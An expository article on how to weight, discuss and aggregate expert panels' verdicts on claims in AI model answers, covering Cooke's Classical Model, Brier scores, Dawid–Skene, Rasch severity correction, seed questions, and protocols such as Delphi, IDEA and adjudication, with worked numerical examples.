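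Four of the six correlations were negative, meaning that highly rated people tended to make smaller errors, so status may predict accuracy slightly. With groups of only 13 to 25 people answering at most ten questions, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Still, an organiser who gives the most eminent professor the deciding vote is relying on a weak signal of accuracy, which seed questions measure directly.

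### Cooke's Classical Model

The best-known system of performance weights is Cooke's Classical Model. Suppose a seed question asks what percentage of patients in a forthcoming trial will still be taking the drug after a year. Each expert gives three quantiles: a low value that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. Dr C gives 20, 45 and 70. Dr D is much more confident and gives 40, 45 and 50.

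The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, with stated probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Once the true answers are known, the organisers count how many fell into each of the expert's bins. They then compare the observed shares *s* with the stated probabilities *p*:

*I*(*s*;*p*) = sum over the four bins of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

*I* is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing. The organisers multiply *I* by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of seed questions, and work out how often an expert whose probabilities were right would get a result at least that large by chance. That p-value is the calibration score, and it comes from a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson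 and Wilson, 2020) mistakenly gives the degrees of freedom as one fewer than the number of seed questions. With ten questions, that error would raise Dr D's score in the table below from 0.002 to 0.09.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which rewards narrow ranges whether or not they contain the true answer. For each question, the organisers fix a range of possible answers, usually the smallest that holds every expert's values and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. The information for the question is the sum over the bins of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of that range that a bin takes up. The score is the average over all the questions.

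An expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score. The table shows each doctor's weight based on ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic short, the calculation uses a range of 0 to 100 and keeps each doctor's values as far apart on every question as they are in the example.

| | Expected | Dr C | Dr D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers below the 5% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Answers between the 5% value and the median | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
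| Answers between the median and the 95% value | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Answers above the 95% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2*N* × *I*(*s*;*p*) | | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| Share of the weight | | 99% | 1% |

Dr D's ranges were supposed to contain nine answers in ten but contained only four. Dr C's contained eight, which gave a calibration score of 0.83. That is the highest possible score on ten questions, because a perfect score would require fractions of an answer in the bins. An expert whose ranges contained all ten answers would score only 0.55, since this suggests that the ranges are too wide. Dr D's information score is almost five times Dr C's, but that cannot make up for a calibration score about 460 times lower. Cooke intends calibration to dominate, and uses information mainly to separate experts with similar calibration.

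The final step is to combine the experts' probability distributions in a weighted average. On the question about the trial, Dr C's values imply a 41% chance that more than half the patients are still taking the drug, and Dr D's imply 5%. Equal weights give 23%. Performance weights give 41% because they leave Dr D with almost no influence.

Experts who score below a cut-off get zero weight. The organisers try different cut-offs, score each pooled result on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, and keep the cut-off whose pooled result has the highest product of calibration and information. This often leaves a few experts with all the weight, and can exclude people with good scores. Cooke says that these experts are not "rejected", because the remaining ones already capture what they had to offer, but a specialist who has spent two weeks rating claims may still be unhappy to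 get zero weight.

Large ratios between experts' calibration scores are good evidence that the experts differ, but they do not measure how much more accurate one expert is than another. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the best expert's score was on average 890,000 times the worst expert's across 33 studies. These scores are p-values, which shrink very quickly as evidence accumulates. If Dr C and Dr D answered twenty questions instead of ten, with the same share of answers in each bin, the ratio between their scores would rise from about 460 to about 450,000, even though neither had become better or worse.

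*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) summarises the further criticisms that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions and that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, experts do best by stating what they really believe. Cooke replies that the full weight, with the cut-off, does have this property in the long run, but ten or twenty questions are too few to count as a long run. Researchers have also tested whether the weights improve judgments on other questions, with conflicting results.

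### Probabilities for true-or-false claims

The Classical Model requires experts to estimate quantities. A claim such as "Metformin does not usually cause weight gain" is either true or false, so an expert cannot give a 5% value for it. A panel can adapt the method by asking experts for the probability that each claim is true and scoring their answers with a proper scoring rule. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where true counts as 1, false counts as 0, and lower scores are better. An expert who gives a claim a 90% probability scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. The organisers then average each expert's scores over all the seed questions.

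Squaring the difference gives experts a reason to state what they actually believe. If an expert thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30, and lower scores are better. Without the squaring, stating 100% would give the better expected score, so experts would have a reason to exaggerate.

The Brier score also replaces Cooke's two scores with one. An expert who says 50% about every claim when half the claims are true is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish true claims from false ones, and gets a mediocre 0.25. Organisers who want to check calibration separately must group the claims by stated probability and see whether, say, about 90% of the "90%" claims are true. That takes many seed questions, because twenty spread evenly over five probability levels leave only four at each.

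The score only ranks the experts, so the organisers have to choose a rule for turning scores into weights. They should publish the rule before they see the results.

### Weighted votes

Most panels collect plain verdicts, which the organisers can treat as votes, giving more weight to those of more accurate experts. If an expert is right with probability *p*, the best weight for their vote is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits the proof to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). The proof assumes that true and false claims are equally common, that the experts err independently and that the organisers know each expert's accuracy.

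Suppose Dr E is right about 90% of claims, and Dr F and Dr G about 70% each. A simple majority is right if Dr E and at least one colleague are right (0.9 × 0.91 = 0.819), or if Dr E is wrong and both colleagues are right (0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049), for a total of 86.8%. Dr E's log-odds weight is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and the others have 0.85 each. Their combined weight is only 1.69, so the weighted panel always follows Dr E, ignoring the other two, and is right 90% of the time.

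In practice, the organisers have to estimate these accuracies. Suppose they put Dr E's accuracy at 90% because Dr E got 18 out of 20 seed questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97 (by Wilson's method), so Dr E's proper weight could be anything from 0.85, the same as the others, to 3.5. If Dr E's true accuracy is 70%, a panel that follows Dr E alone will be right 70% of the time, while a simple majority would be right 78.4% of the time. That is a loss of over eight percentage points, compared with a gain of just over three if the 90% estimate is exactly right. The weights help only if Dr E's accuracy is above about 84.5%.

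A perfect score causes even more trouble, since 20 out of 20 gives an infinite weight. A standard fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everyone's record, which brings the weight down to ln(21/1), or about 3.0. Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a more cautious weight for small samples, *p* − ½. Dr E would get 0.4 and the other two 0.2 each, so if both disagreed with Dr E, the vote would be tied. They note that this caution prevents the panel from taking full advantage of one outstanding expert.

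Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure when most claims are true, as they usually are in answers from good models. If 90% of the seed claims are true, an expert who marks everything as true will score 90% and get a weight of 2.20 without distinguishing true claims from false ones. The organisers need to measure separately how often each expert accepts true claims and how often they catch false ones.

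Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of how much this matters. It concerns the meanings of words, but it works equally well for claims. Suppose 20% of claims are false, and two experts mark a claim false while a third marks it true. The two who object catch 75% and 65% of false claims, but they also wrongly reject 40% and 30% of true ones. The third catches 90% and wrongly rejects 20%. To compare the two possibilities, the organisers multiply the share of claims of each kind by the chance that each expert would have given that verdict:

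- if the claim is false: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- if the claim is true: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The claim therefore has an 89% chance of being true, although the majority marked it false.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Seed questions take work to write, and they may not be necessary. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had in mind the mistakes doctors make when compiling a patient's record. The method starts with a guess about which verdicts are right, usually the majority's, and estimates each expert's error rates from that guess. It then uses the error rates to calculate how likely each claim is to be true, as in the calculation above. Next it re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities,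 counting a claim with an 80% chance of being true as 0.8 of a true claim and 0.2 of a false one, and it repeats these two steps.

Suppose Drs E, F and G from the earlier example have judged 1,000 claims, half of them true. To keep the table small, suppose also that each expert errs equally often on true and false claims. All three agree on 450 claims. Dr E disagrees with both colleagues on 130, and Drs F and G each do so on 210. Independent experts with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 would produce these numbers on average, but the organisers see only the verdicts.

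| Round | Chance that Dr E is right when alone | Dr E's estimated accuracy | Dr F's and Dr G's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (majority assumed right) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| After many more rounds | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

At the start, Dr E has sided with the majority on 870 claims, and the other two experts have each done so on 790. Using those figures as accuracies, the odds that Dr E is right when disagreeing with both of the others are 0.87/0.13 to (0.79/0.21)², or about 6.7 to 14.2. That is a probability of 0.32, so in the first round each of the 130 claims on which Dr E stands alone counts as 0.32 of a success for Dr E. The new estimates raise Dr E's accuracy relative to the others', and by round 7 the method is overruling the majority. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow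 but sure", ends with the true accuracies without using an answer key.

The gains from weighting can be large when experts' error rates differ between true and false items. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators who missed real matches more often than they raised false ones. With three annotators per item, a simple majority and votes weighted by overall reliability each recovered 79.4% of the correct labels, while Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%. Two of the twelve annotators were adversarial, so a panel of well-meaning specialists might gain less.

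*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) discusses how Dawid–Skene can fit the same verdicts equally well with opposite answers. The verdicts of Drs E, F and G, for example, would fit just as well if every true claim were really false and the three had accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The organisers can rule this out by requiring experts to be better than chance. More seriously, the basic model treats all claims of the same kind as equally difficult. Hard claims tend to mislead several experts at once, so the experts' errors are not independent.

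The method can fail badly when experts share errors. Suppose Dr F and Dr G learned from the same outdated textbook and give identical verdicts on every claim, which are right 70% of the time. Dr E, who is right 90% of the time, disagrees with them on 34% of claims. The method rates Drs F and G as always right and Dr E as right only 66% of the time. When Dr E disagrees with both of them, Dr E is right 79% of the time, but the method estimates that chance as zero. More rounds do not help, because this wrong answer fits the verdicts perfectly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests of AI models on true-or-false claims, where agreement on a false claim can be mistaken for evidence that it is correct.

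Seed questions would show that Drs F and G are right only 70% of the time. But knowing each expert's accuracy is not enough if the organisers treat the verdicts as independent, since two experts who always agree provide only as much evidence as one. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case with three raters in which the usual calculation gives near-certainty to the wrong label, even with the correct error rates for every rater. They propose a model that also estimates how strongly raters' verdicts are correlated, and it did better than the standard methods on three tasks with six AI judges. An expert panel is likely to have too few items rated in common to estimate so many extra quantities reliably, so choosing experts with different training is probably more practical.

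### Correcting for severity instead

An expert who often disagrees with colleagues may be harsher. Giving such an expert less weight wastes information, because a harsh expert can still be very good at telling better claims from worse ones. The alternative is to estimate each expert's severity and subtract it.

The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre published in 1989 and which testing companies use for marking essays. For a rating scale, the model is:

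ln(chance of a given score / chance of the score one step below) = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for that score

When experts can only accept or reject a claim, the model predicts the log-odds that an expert accepts it. If an expert of average severity has an 80% chance of accepting a claim, an expert one unit more severe has a 60% chance, and an expert one unit more lenient has a 92% chance. The organisers can then estimate how an average expert would have judged a claim that only a severe expert rated.

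This works only if the experts' assignments overlap. If Dr A rates one model's answers and Dr B rates another's, nobody can tell whether a gap in the scores comes from the models or the doctors. Anchor items, which every expert rates, provide this overlap. If the aim is just to rank models, a simpler solution is to have every expert rate the same number of answers from each model, so that a harsh expert lowers every model's score by roughly the same amount.

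Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to 15 raters' scores for summaries of news articles. The raters scored factual accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also overused the middle of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people.

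The adjustment can change a ranking, but there was no independent measure of quality to check whether the new ranking is better. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept. They fitted a separate model for each system because a joint one would not work, so the adjusted scores for different systems may not be on quite the same scale.

Severity adjustment also does not show which standard is correct. It moves everyone towards the panel's average, which makes the result worse if the harshest doctor is the only one applying the rubric properly. Seed questions can help because they show whether an expert is rejecting true claims or colleagues are accepting false ones, so the two methods work better together than alone. Severity can also drift during a long rating job, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes, so the organisers should spread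 anchor items and seed questions throughout the work.

The same statistical model can put AI judges and people on one scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used it to compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech and found systematic differences in severity and in use of the rating scale. Organisers who add an AI judge to a panel should therefore estimate its severity as they would a new expert's.

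### Writing seed questions about AI claims

A seed question needs an answer that the organisers know for certain but the experts cannot remember or look up. Burgman and colleagues took theirs from sources such as regulators' databases and experimental results not yet published. A participant, usually the person who had arranged the workshop, then confirmed that the questions were reasonable. A panel on AI claims would do better to ask a specialist who will not be rating.

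Williams and colleagues repeat earlier advice that seed questions should preferably ask about future events rather than past ones. The questions should also preferably come from the experts' own field rather than a neighbouring one, though these are harder to write. For AI claims, the closest equivalent to a prediction is a claim that is settled shortly after the experts rate it. For example, the organisers might have the experts rate claims about a trial whose results come out next week, or about a court case awaiting judgment. Such claims test judgment under uncertainty, but they are a poor test of checking claims against documents, which is what many panels do.

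Planted errors test how well experts check claims. The organisers take a true claim from a model's answer, confirm it in a reliable source and change one detail. "Metformin works mainly by cutting the amount of sugar the liver releases" might become "Metformin works mainly by making the pancreas release more insulin", which is how a different class of diabetes drug works. The change should resemble the mistakes models make, such as a wrong date, a missing exception or a real court ruling cited for something it did not decide. A second person should confirm that the altered claim is false. The sentence about metformin and kidney disease would make a bad planted error, because Dr A and Dr B disagreed about it though neither lacked knowledge.

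The seeds must also include unaltered true claims, or an expert who rejected everything would get full marks. But they need a higher share of false claims than real answers contain. If about 4% of claims are false, as with Claude's answers in NewsBench, twenty seeds in the same proportion would include only one false claim. An even split gives ten of each, which is still few, because an expert who catches nine out of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 60% to 98%.

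The seeds should be about as difficult as the claims the panel will rate. Seeds that everyone gets right cannot show which experts judge better, and much harder ones may reward knowledge of specialist trivia. A small trial with outside specialists will show which seeds to drop. The rest should match the real claims in topic, length and type, and appear among them unmarked, so that experts take the same care over both. Drawing seeds from many sources also helps, because related seeds provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

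There is no agreed number of seeds. Williams and colleagues cite one estimate that the Classical Model probably needs more than 10, and another that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. For plain verdicts, estimating an accuracy of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 seeds. Few panels can manage that many, so most would be wise to use their seeds to identify clearly unreliable experts, and to give the others nearly equal weights.

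The organisers also have to keep the seeds secret while the panel is working, which conflicts with letting others repeat the study. Professional testing programmes face the same problem. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, they publish their specifications and evidence of validity but withhold the live questions and answer keys. A panel that rates models only once can publish its seeds afterwards. If it plans to reuse the seeds, it can publish the instructions for writing them and a few retired examples.

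## The case for settling disagreement and the case for reporting it

Weighting changes how much each verdict counts, but if an expert misread a claim, the mistake stays in the data. Many researchers in expert elicitation would rather have the experts explain their reasons to one another and judge again, because they assume a split usually means someone has misunderstood the item or lacks a fact that a colleague could supply. Others, mostly researchers who study how people label text for machine learning, argue that some splits contain information that a majority vote discards. The choice affects many verdicts. In HealthBench, a large test of AI answers to health questions, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026).

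Discussion can help people correct mistakes in their estimates. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), participants predicted how many crown-of-thorns starfish surveyors would find per two-minute tow at Rib Reef, on the Great Barrier Reef. One participant answered 60, noticed the mistake during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. Another had the reef's location wrong and lowered an estimate to 4 after checking. The surveyors found 0.14 starfish per tow. Performance weights might have reduced these two people's influence but would not have corrected either mistake.

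### Three ways to discuss and one way to decide

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares procedures for collecting expert judgments in health care. Three of these, Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework, let experts learn what their colleagues think before giving their final answers. Panels that rate AI answers often use adjudication instead, where another expert or group decides the items on which the first experts disagree.

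| Procedure | What people see before the final judgment | What is anonymous | Must the group agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | A summary of the group's answers, ideally with reasons | Everything | Originally yes, but some versions average the last answers |
| IDEA | Colleagues' answers and a discussion of the reasons | The second estimate, and the first where possible | No |
| Sheffield framework | Colleagues' first answers and a face-to-face discussion | At most the first answers | Yes |
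| Senior adjudication | The disputed item, often with the first experts' verdicts or comments | Whatever the organisers choose to hide | No, the adjudicator decides |

In Delphi, experts answer alone, receive a summary from a facilitator and answer again, without talking to one another. The rounds continue until the experts reach consensus, which has no standard definition. Soares and colleagues report thresholds from 51% to 80% agreement, so agreement among six of ten experts would count as consensus in some studies but not in others. A version from the European Food Safety Authority avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds and averaging the final answers.

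IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first research the question and answer it privately. The facilitator shows them their group's answers and asks people at both extremes to explain their reasoning. Everyone then gives a second estimate anonymously, and the organisers average these estimates, with or without performance weights.

For quantities, IDEA uses a four-step question in which the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the probability that the truth lies between the two limits. Letting experts choose this confidence level seems to make them less overconfident, but ranges with different confidence levels are hard to compare, so the organisers rescale them all to the same level, usually 80%. Suppose an expert gives a range of 10 to 40, a best estimate of 20 and a confidence of 60%. The organisers multiply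 each limit's distance from 20 by 80/60, which stretches the range to about 6.7 to 46.7. An expert who thinks the new range is too wide can change it in the second round. For a true-or-false claim, the expert gives only the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that the claim is true.

In the Sheffield framework, experts also answer privately first, but they then meet and try to agree on one answer. If they can't, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views after hearing the discussion. For example, if three doctors accept a claim and two reject it, they might agree that such an observer would put its probability at 65%, even if none of them would give that figure themselves. Soares and colleagues warn that procedures that aim for consensus can understate the group's uncertainty. The imaginary observer is meant to prevent this,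 but the method needs an experienced facilitator.

Adjudication is quicker because only one person reviews the disputed items. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested AI answers about patients with a blood cancer. When two annotators disagreed, or one declined to answer, a senior haematologist decided, using the same patient records and cut-off date. The haematologist also recorded whether the disagreement would have changed a clinical decision, which helps readers judge how much it matters. The evaluation dropped questions that both annotators or the haematologist declined to answer. This rule is reasonable, but the dropped questions are probably among the hardest, so a panel that follows it should publish how many it dropped.

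In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a senior expert settles ordinary disagreements, much as NewsBench's senior experts did. When experts keep disagreeing about the same standard, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary, and the organisers use the pattern of disagreement to revise the rubric.

### Does discussion improve the answers?

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 14 predictions about the reef, such as water temperatures and catches of coral trout. They randomly assigned 76 participants of varying expertise to eight groups. The groups discussed their first estimates by email for ten days, and 58 people stayed for the second round. The researchers could score only 13 predictions because the method for recording stranded turtles changed during the study.

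Of the 44 people who revised a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The average estimate also improved in six of the eight groups. The share of the groups' 80% ranges that contained the truth rose from 69% to 77%, and the ranges did not get wider.

These results favour discussion, but the gains for groups were small. When a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth in a median of 52% of cases (95% confidence interval 44 to 60%), which is close to chance. The helpful changes were probably larger than the harmful ones. On the study's error score, where 0 is perfect, the median was 0.042 for individuals and about 0.032 for group averages before any discussion. After discussion, the groups' score fell to 0.027. Averaging therefore reduced error more than ten days of email discussion did, and it took no extra time from the experts. Some of the later gain may have come from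 the facilitator, who clarified two ambiguous questions after the first round.

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, studied a larger group over four years. In a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, 150 of their participants, from self-taught amateurs to intelligence analysts, estimated the probabilities of yes-or-no events. Each participant assessed some of the 155 events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. Participants made their estimates alone, discussed the questions online in groups of about ten, and then estimated again. Most of those who changed their estimates moved towards the actual outcome.

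Participants who posted more comments and shared and read more sources had better scores. Hanea and colleagues take this as support for discussion, though diligent people may simply be better forecasters. Participants also became more confident, but their confidence was not clearly related to how active they were. Hanea and colleagues suspect that seeing other people's ranges was enough to raise it, which would be a bad reason for an expert to become more certain.

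The same tournament offers weak support for performance weights. Groups of the previous year's best forecasters did better than the others, and weighting the members of one such group by Cooke's method slightly improved its results, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Neither study had a comparison group that judged twice without talking, so some people may have improved just by thinking again. Better individual scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because experts can improve by moving towards one another. Suppose five experts put the probability that a claim is true at 90%, 80%, 70%, 30% and 30%, an average of 60%. They have a discussion that reveals nothing new, and afterwards all of them say 60%. If the claim is true, their average Brier score falls from 0.224 to 0.16. If it is false, the score falls from 0.424 to 0.36. The individuals have improved by 0.064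 either way, but the panel's answer is still 60%. This follows from a general rule for squared errors:

average error of the experts = error of their average + variance of their answers

Discussion that only brings experts' judgments closer together reduces their variance but doesn't change the error of their average. A fair test of discussion therefore compares the error of the group's average before and after, and Hemming and colleagues found the smaller gain on this measure.

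### Deference and lost independence

Discussion can also make a panel worse. Hanea and colleagues note that experts who discuss their answers face to face may give in to a dominant colleague, trust someone's judgment because of an unrelated achievement, or conform to avoid standing out. Status is a poor reason to defer to a colleague, since peer ratings barely predicted accuracy in the workshops Burgman and colleagues studied. The most accurate participants on the reef questions were also not the ones their peers had recommended.

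Suppose a panel has one senior and two junior experts, each right about 80% of claims, and they err independently. The panel will be unanimous on 52% of claims, and its majority verdict will be right on 89.6%. If the junior experts start copying the senior one, the panel will always be unanimous, but its verdict will be right on only 80% of claims.

IDEA's anonymous second estimate is a sensible protection against pressure to conform, because an expert can appear to agree during the discussion and still record a different view. Hanea and colleagues report that participants' answers were about as correlated after discussion as before. That is reassuring for anonymous online groups, but experts from a hospital department may behave differently when their department head is on the panel.

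*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found that language models converged after consulting one another but gained little accuracy. AI agents answered medical questions, consulted one another and voted again. On questions where they had first split two to one, their final answers were between 3.5 percentage points less accurate and 1.6 points more accurate than the original majority's. Many of these votes became unanimous whether or not the majority was right. Among the unanimous votes, the level of agreement before consultation still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 59 to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human experts may learn more from each other than these agents did, but any panel can easily keep its first-round verdicts in case early disagreement also helps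 to identify its errors.

Experts who discuss a disagreement do not always adopt the majority's view. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), three readers had split over whether each of 152 administrative texts described research. When they settled the cases together, they kept the original majority's label for only 99. They changed 46 of the other 53 labels to "research", and research's share of the money attached to these texts rose from 47% to 67%. The final labels matched one reader's first labels on 109 texts and another's on only 57. The labels alone can't show whether the reader with 109 matches had the best arguments or was the most forceful.

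### What adjudicators miss

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested adjudication on chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Reviewers, including medical professionals, students and AI researchers, first looked for errors in 1,741 sections of text. They were unanimous on 1,339 sections, but found an error in only six of those.

That was largely because the reviewers had missed errors. Cecil and Freedman also had GPT-5 look for errors, and it flagged 389 sections that no reviewer had. They sent these to medical experts, along with the sections on which reviewers had split and a few others. The experts confirmed about 90% of all GPT-5's flags in this pool. Even if every flag they rejected was among the 389, the experts found errors in more than 300 of those sections. A panel that adjudicated only its splits would have missed these errors.

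Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that the experts may have been too ready to agree, because they saw the reviewers' and GPT-5's comments before giving their final verdict. But the experts also made an initial judgment without the comments, and 35% of those judgments reported a major error, so suggestion can't explain all the errors they reported. Asking for a verdict before showing comments is a good rule for any adjudicator.

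Adding a second adjudicator showed that the verdict often depended on who adjudicated. Two medical experts disagreed on 22 of 114 sections (19%), and two fact-checkers disagreed on 66 of 203 (33%). The medical experts' agreement was barely above chance, with an alpha of 0.05, because they marked most sections as wrong and so would often have agreed by chance. When one of them found no error, the other agreed only 15% of the time. The sections were harder than average, since something had already suggested an error in nearly all of them, but these are the sections that adjudicators have to decide. In 12% of their judgments, the medical experts said they needed to do more research, which a brief adjudication may not allow.

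Collecting more verdicts can reduce reliance on a single adjudicator. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) combined ratings from several physicians and collected more for selected answers. This settled most labels and preserved a record of the disagreement.

### Splits as information

Such a record is most useful if some splits are not mistakes. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) had people read medical sentences and label the relationship between two highlighted terms. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. They split over one about using DDT, when antibiotics were scarce, against the insects that spread typhus. That sentence only suggests that antibiotics treat the disease. Aroyo and Welty treat the split as a measure of how vague the sentence is, and a majority vote would discard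 that information.

They also object to detailed guidelines, which they say remove disagreement without improving the labels. Their example is a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky goes somewhere "to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". One set of guidelines told labellers to record her as located in the capital. Labellers who follow that rule will agree on a label that contradicts the natural reading, which is that she is somewhere else.

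Aroyo and Welty conclude that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which goes far beyond their evidence. They asked annotators what a sentence expressed, not whether it was true. Medical experts sometimes did badly at this because they marked a causal link they knew was real but the sentence never mentioned. A panel that judges facts would hire experts for that knowledge.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes a more careful case by distinguishing errors, such as lapses of attention, from plausible variation, where an item is ambiguous or has more than one acceptable answer. Plank accepts that a single truth makes sense for questions like the capital of Italy, but often not for questions about meaning or offensiveness. Telling the two kinds of disagreement apart is still an open problem, and a panel has to solve it before it can decide which disagreements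 to keep.

The best recent evidence about experts comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on eight qualities after a 90-minute session discussing the rubric and practice examples. Their intraclass correlation was between 0.09 and 0.30 for every quality, including 0.20 for correctness. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

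The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether responses made the AI's limits clear. One gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5, because few reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. When the second gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and averaging those scores to 3 would represent neither standard.

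Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such differences. That is plausible for disagreements about what an AI ought to do, but their study does not rule out that discussion could help, because the psychiatrists never revisited the responses they disagreed on, as they would have in Delphi or IDEA. A one-line rule about whether a response must identify itself as AI would probably have raised agreement on that quality too, though it would not have shown which standard is better for patients.

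### Two models with the same score

The simplest way to preserve a disagreement worth keeping is to publish every expert's verdict on every claim, with a code in place of each name. Plank urges researchers to do this even if they can do so for only a small part of the data. Hemming and colleagues released the estimates from both rounds after removing names and workplaces. Common practice falls well short of this. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that 46% of labelled datasets did not clearly report how their makers had settled disagreements.

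The individual verdicts can change how two models compare. Suppose five experts judge 100 claims from each of two models.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that no expert calls false | 85 | 60 |
| Claims that two experts call false | 5 | 30 |
| Claims that three experts call false | 0 | 4 |
| Claims that all five call false | 10 | 6 |
| **Accuracy by majority vote** | **90%** | **90%** |
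| Average share of experts who call a claim false | 12% | 20% |
| Accuracy on claims where all five agree | 89% (85 of 95) | 91% (60 of 66) |
| Contested claims | 5 | 34 |

The models tie by majority vote, but the full set of verdicts shows that Model X makes more claims that every expert rejects, while Model Y makes far more that divide the experts. Someone who mainly fears plain errors might prefer Y, while someone who wants answers that most specialists would endorse would choose X. Model Y's answers might address harder questions or be vaguer, so the organisers should read the 34 contested claims before explaining the difference.

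A panel's verdicts on a single claim only roughly indicate what the whole profession thinks. If specialists are evenly divided, the share of the panel that accepts the claim has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five experts and 13 points with 15. Aroyo and Welty found that the overall pattern of labels stabilized only with at least 15 readers per sentence, and few expert-panel studies can afford that many. Averages over many claims vary much less, so a small panel can still compare models by their averages.

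A distribution of expert verdicts can also serve as the target for an AI judge that gives probabilities. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) contrasts this with scoring against the majority verdict. Suppose three of five experts accept a claim, and one AI judge gives it a 60% chance of being true while another gives it 99%. If the majority verdict is treated as the truth, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.0001, so the second judge looks far better. If the target is instead the share of experts who accepted the claim, 0.6, the squared errors are 0 and 0.15, and the first judge scores better.

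Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has the same formula as the *I*(*s*;*p*) in Cooke's calibration score. In this case, *s* is the share of experts giving each verdict and *p* is the AI judge's probability for it. The divergence is 0 for the first judge and about 1.18 for the second. The second value is high because the measure heavily penalises giving almost no chance to a verdict that 40% of experts reached. Plank also lists entropy correlation, which measures whether a model is least certain about the items that most divide people.

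### Whether a factual claim has one answer

These scores treat the experts' split as the target, which makes sense for matters of taste. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota et al., 2026), for example, nine experts judged business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness, where they could reasonably differ. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania et al., 2026) reviews 346 papers and argues that consensus labels erase meaningful disagreement, but many of its examples are judgments shaped by people's identity and experience, such as those about hate speech or safety on the street.

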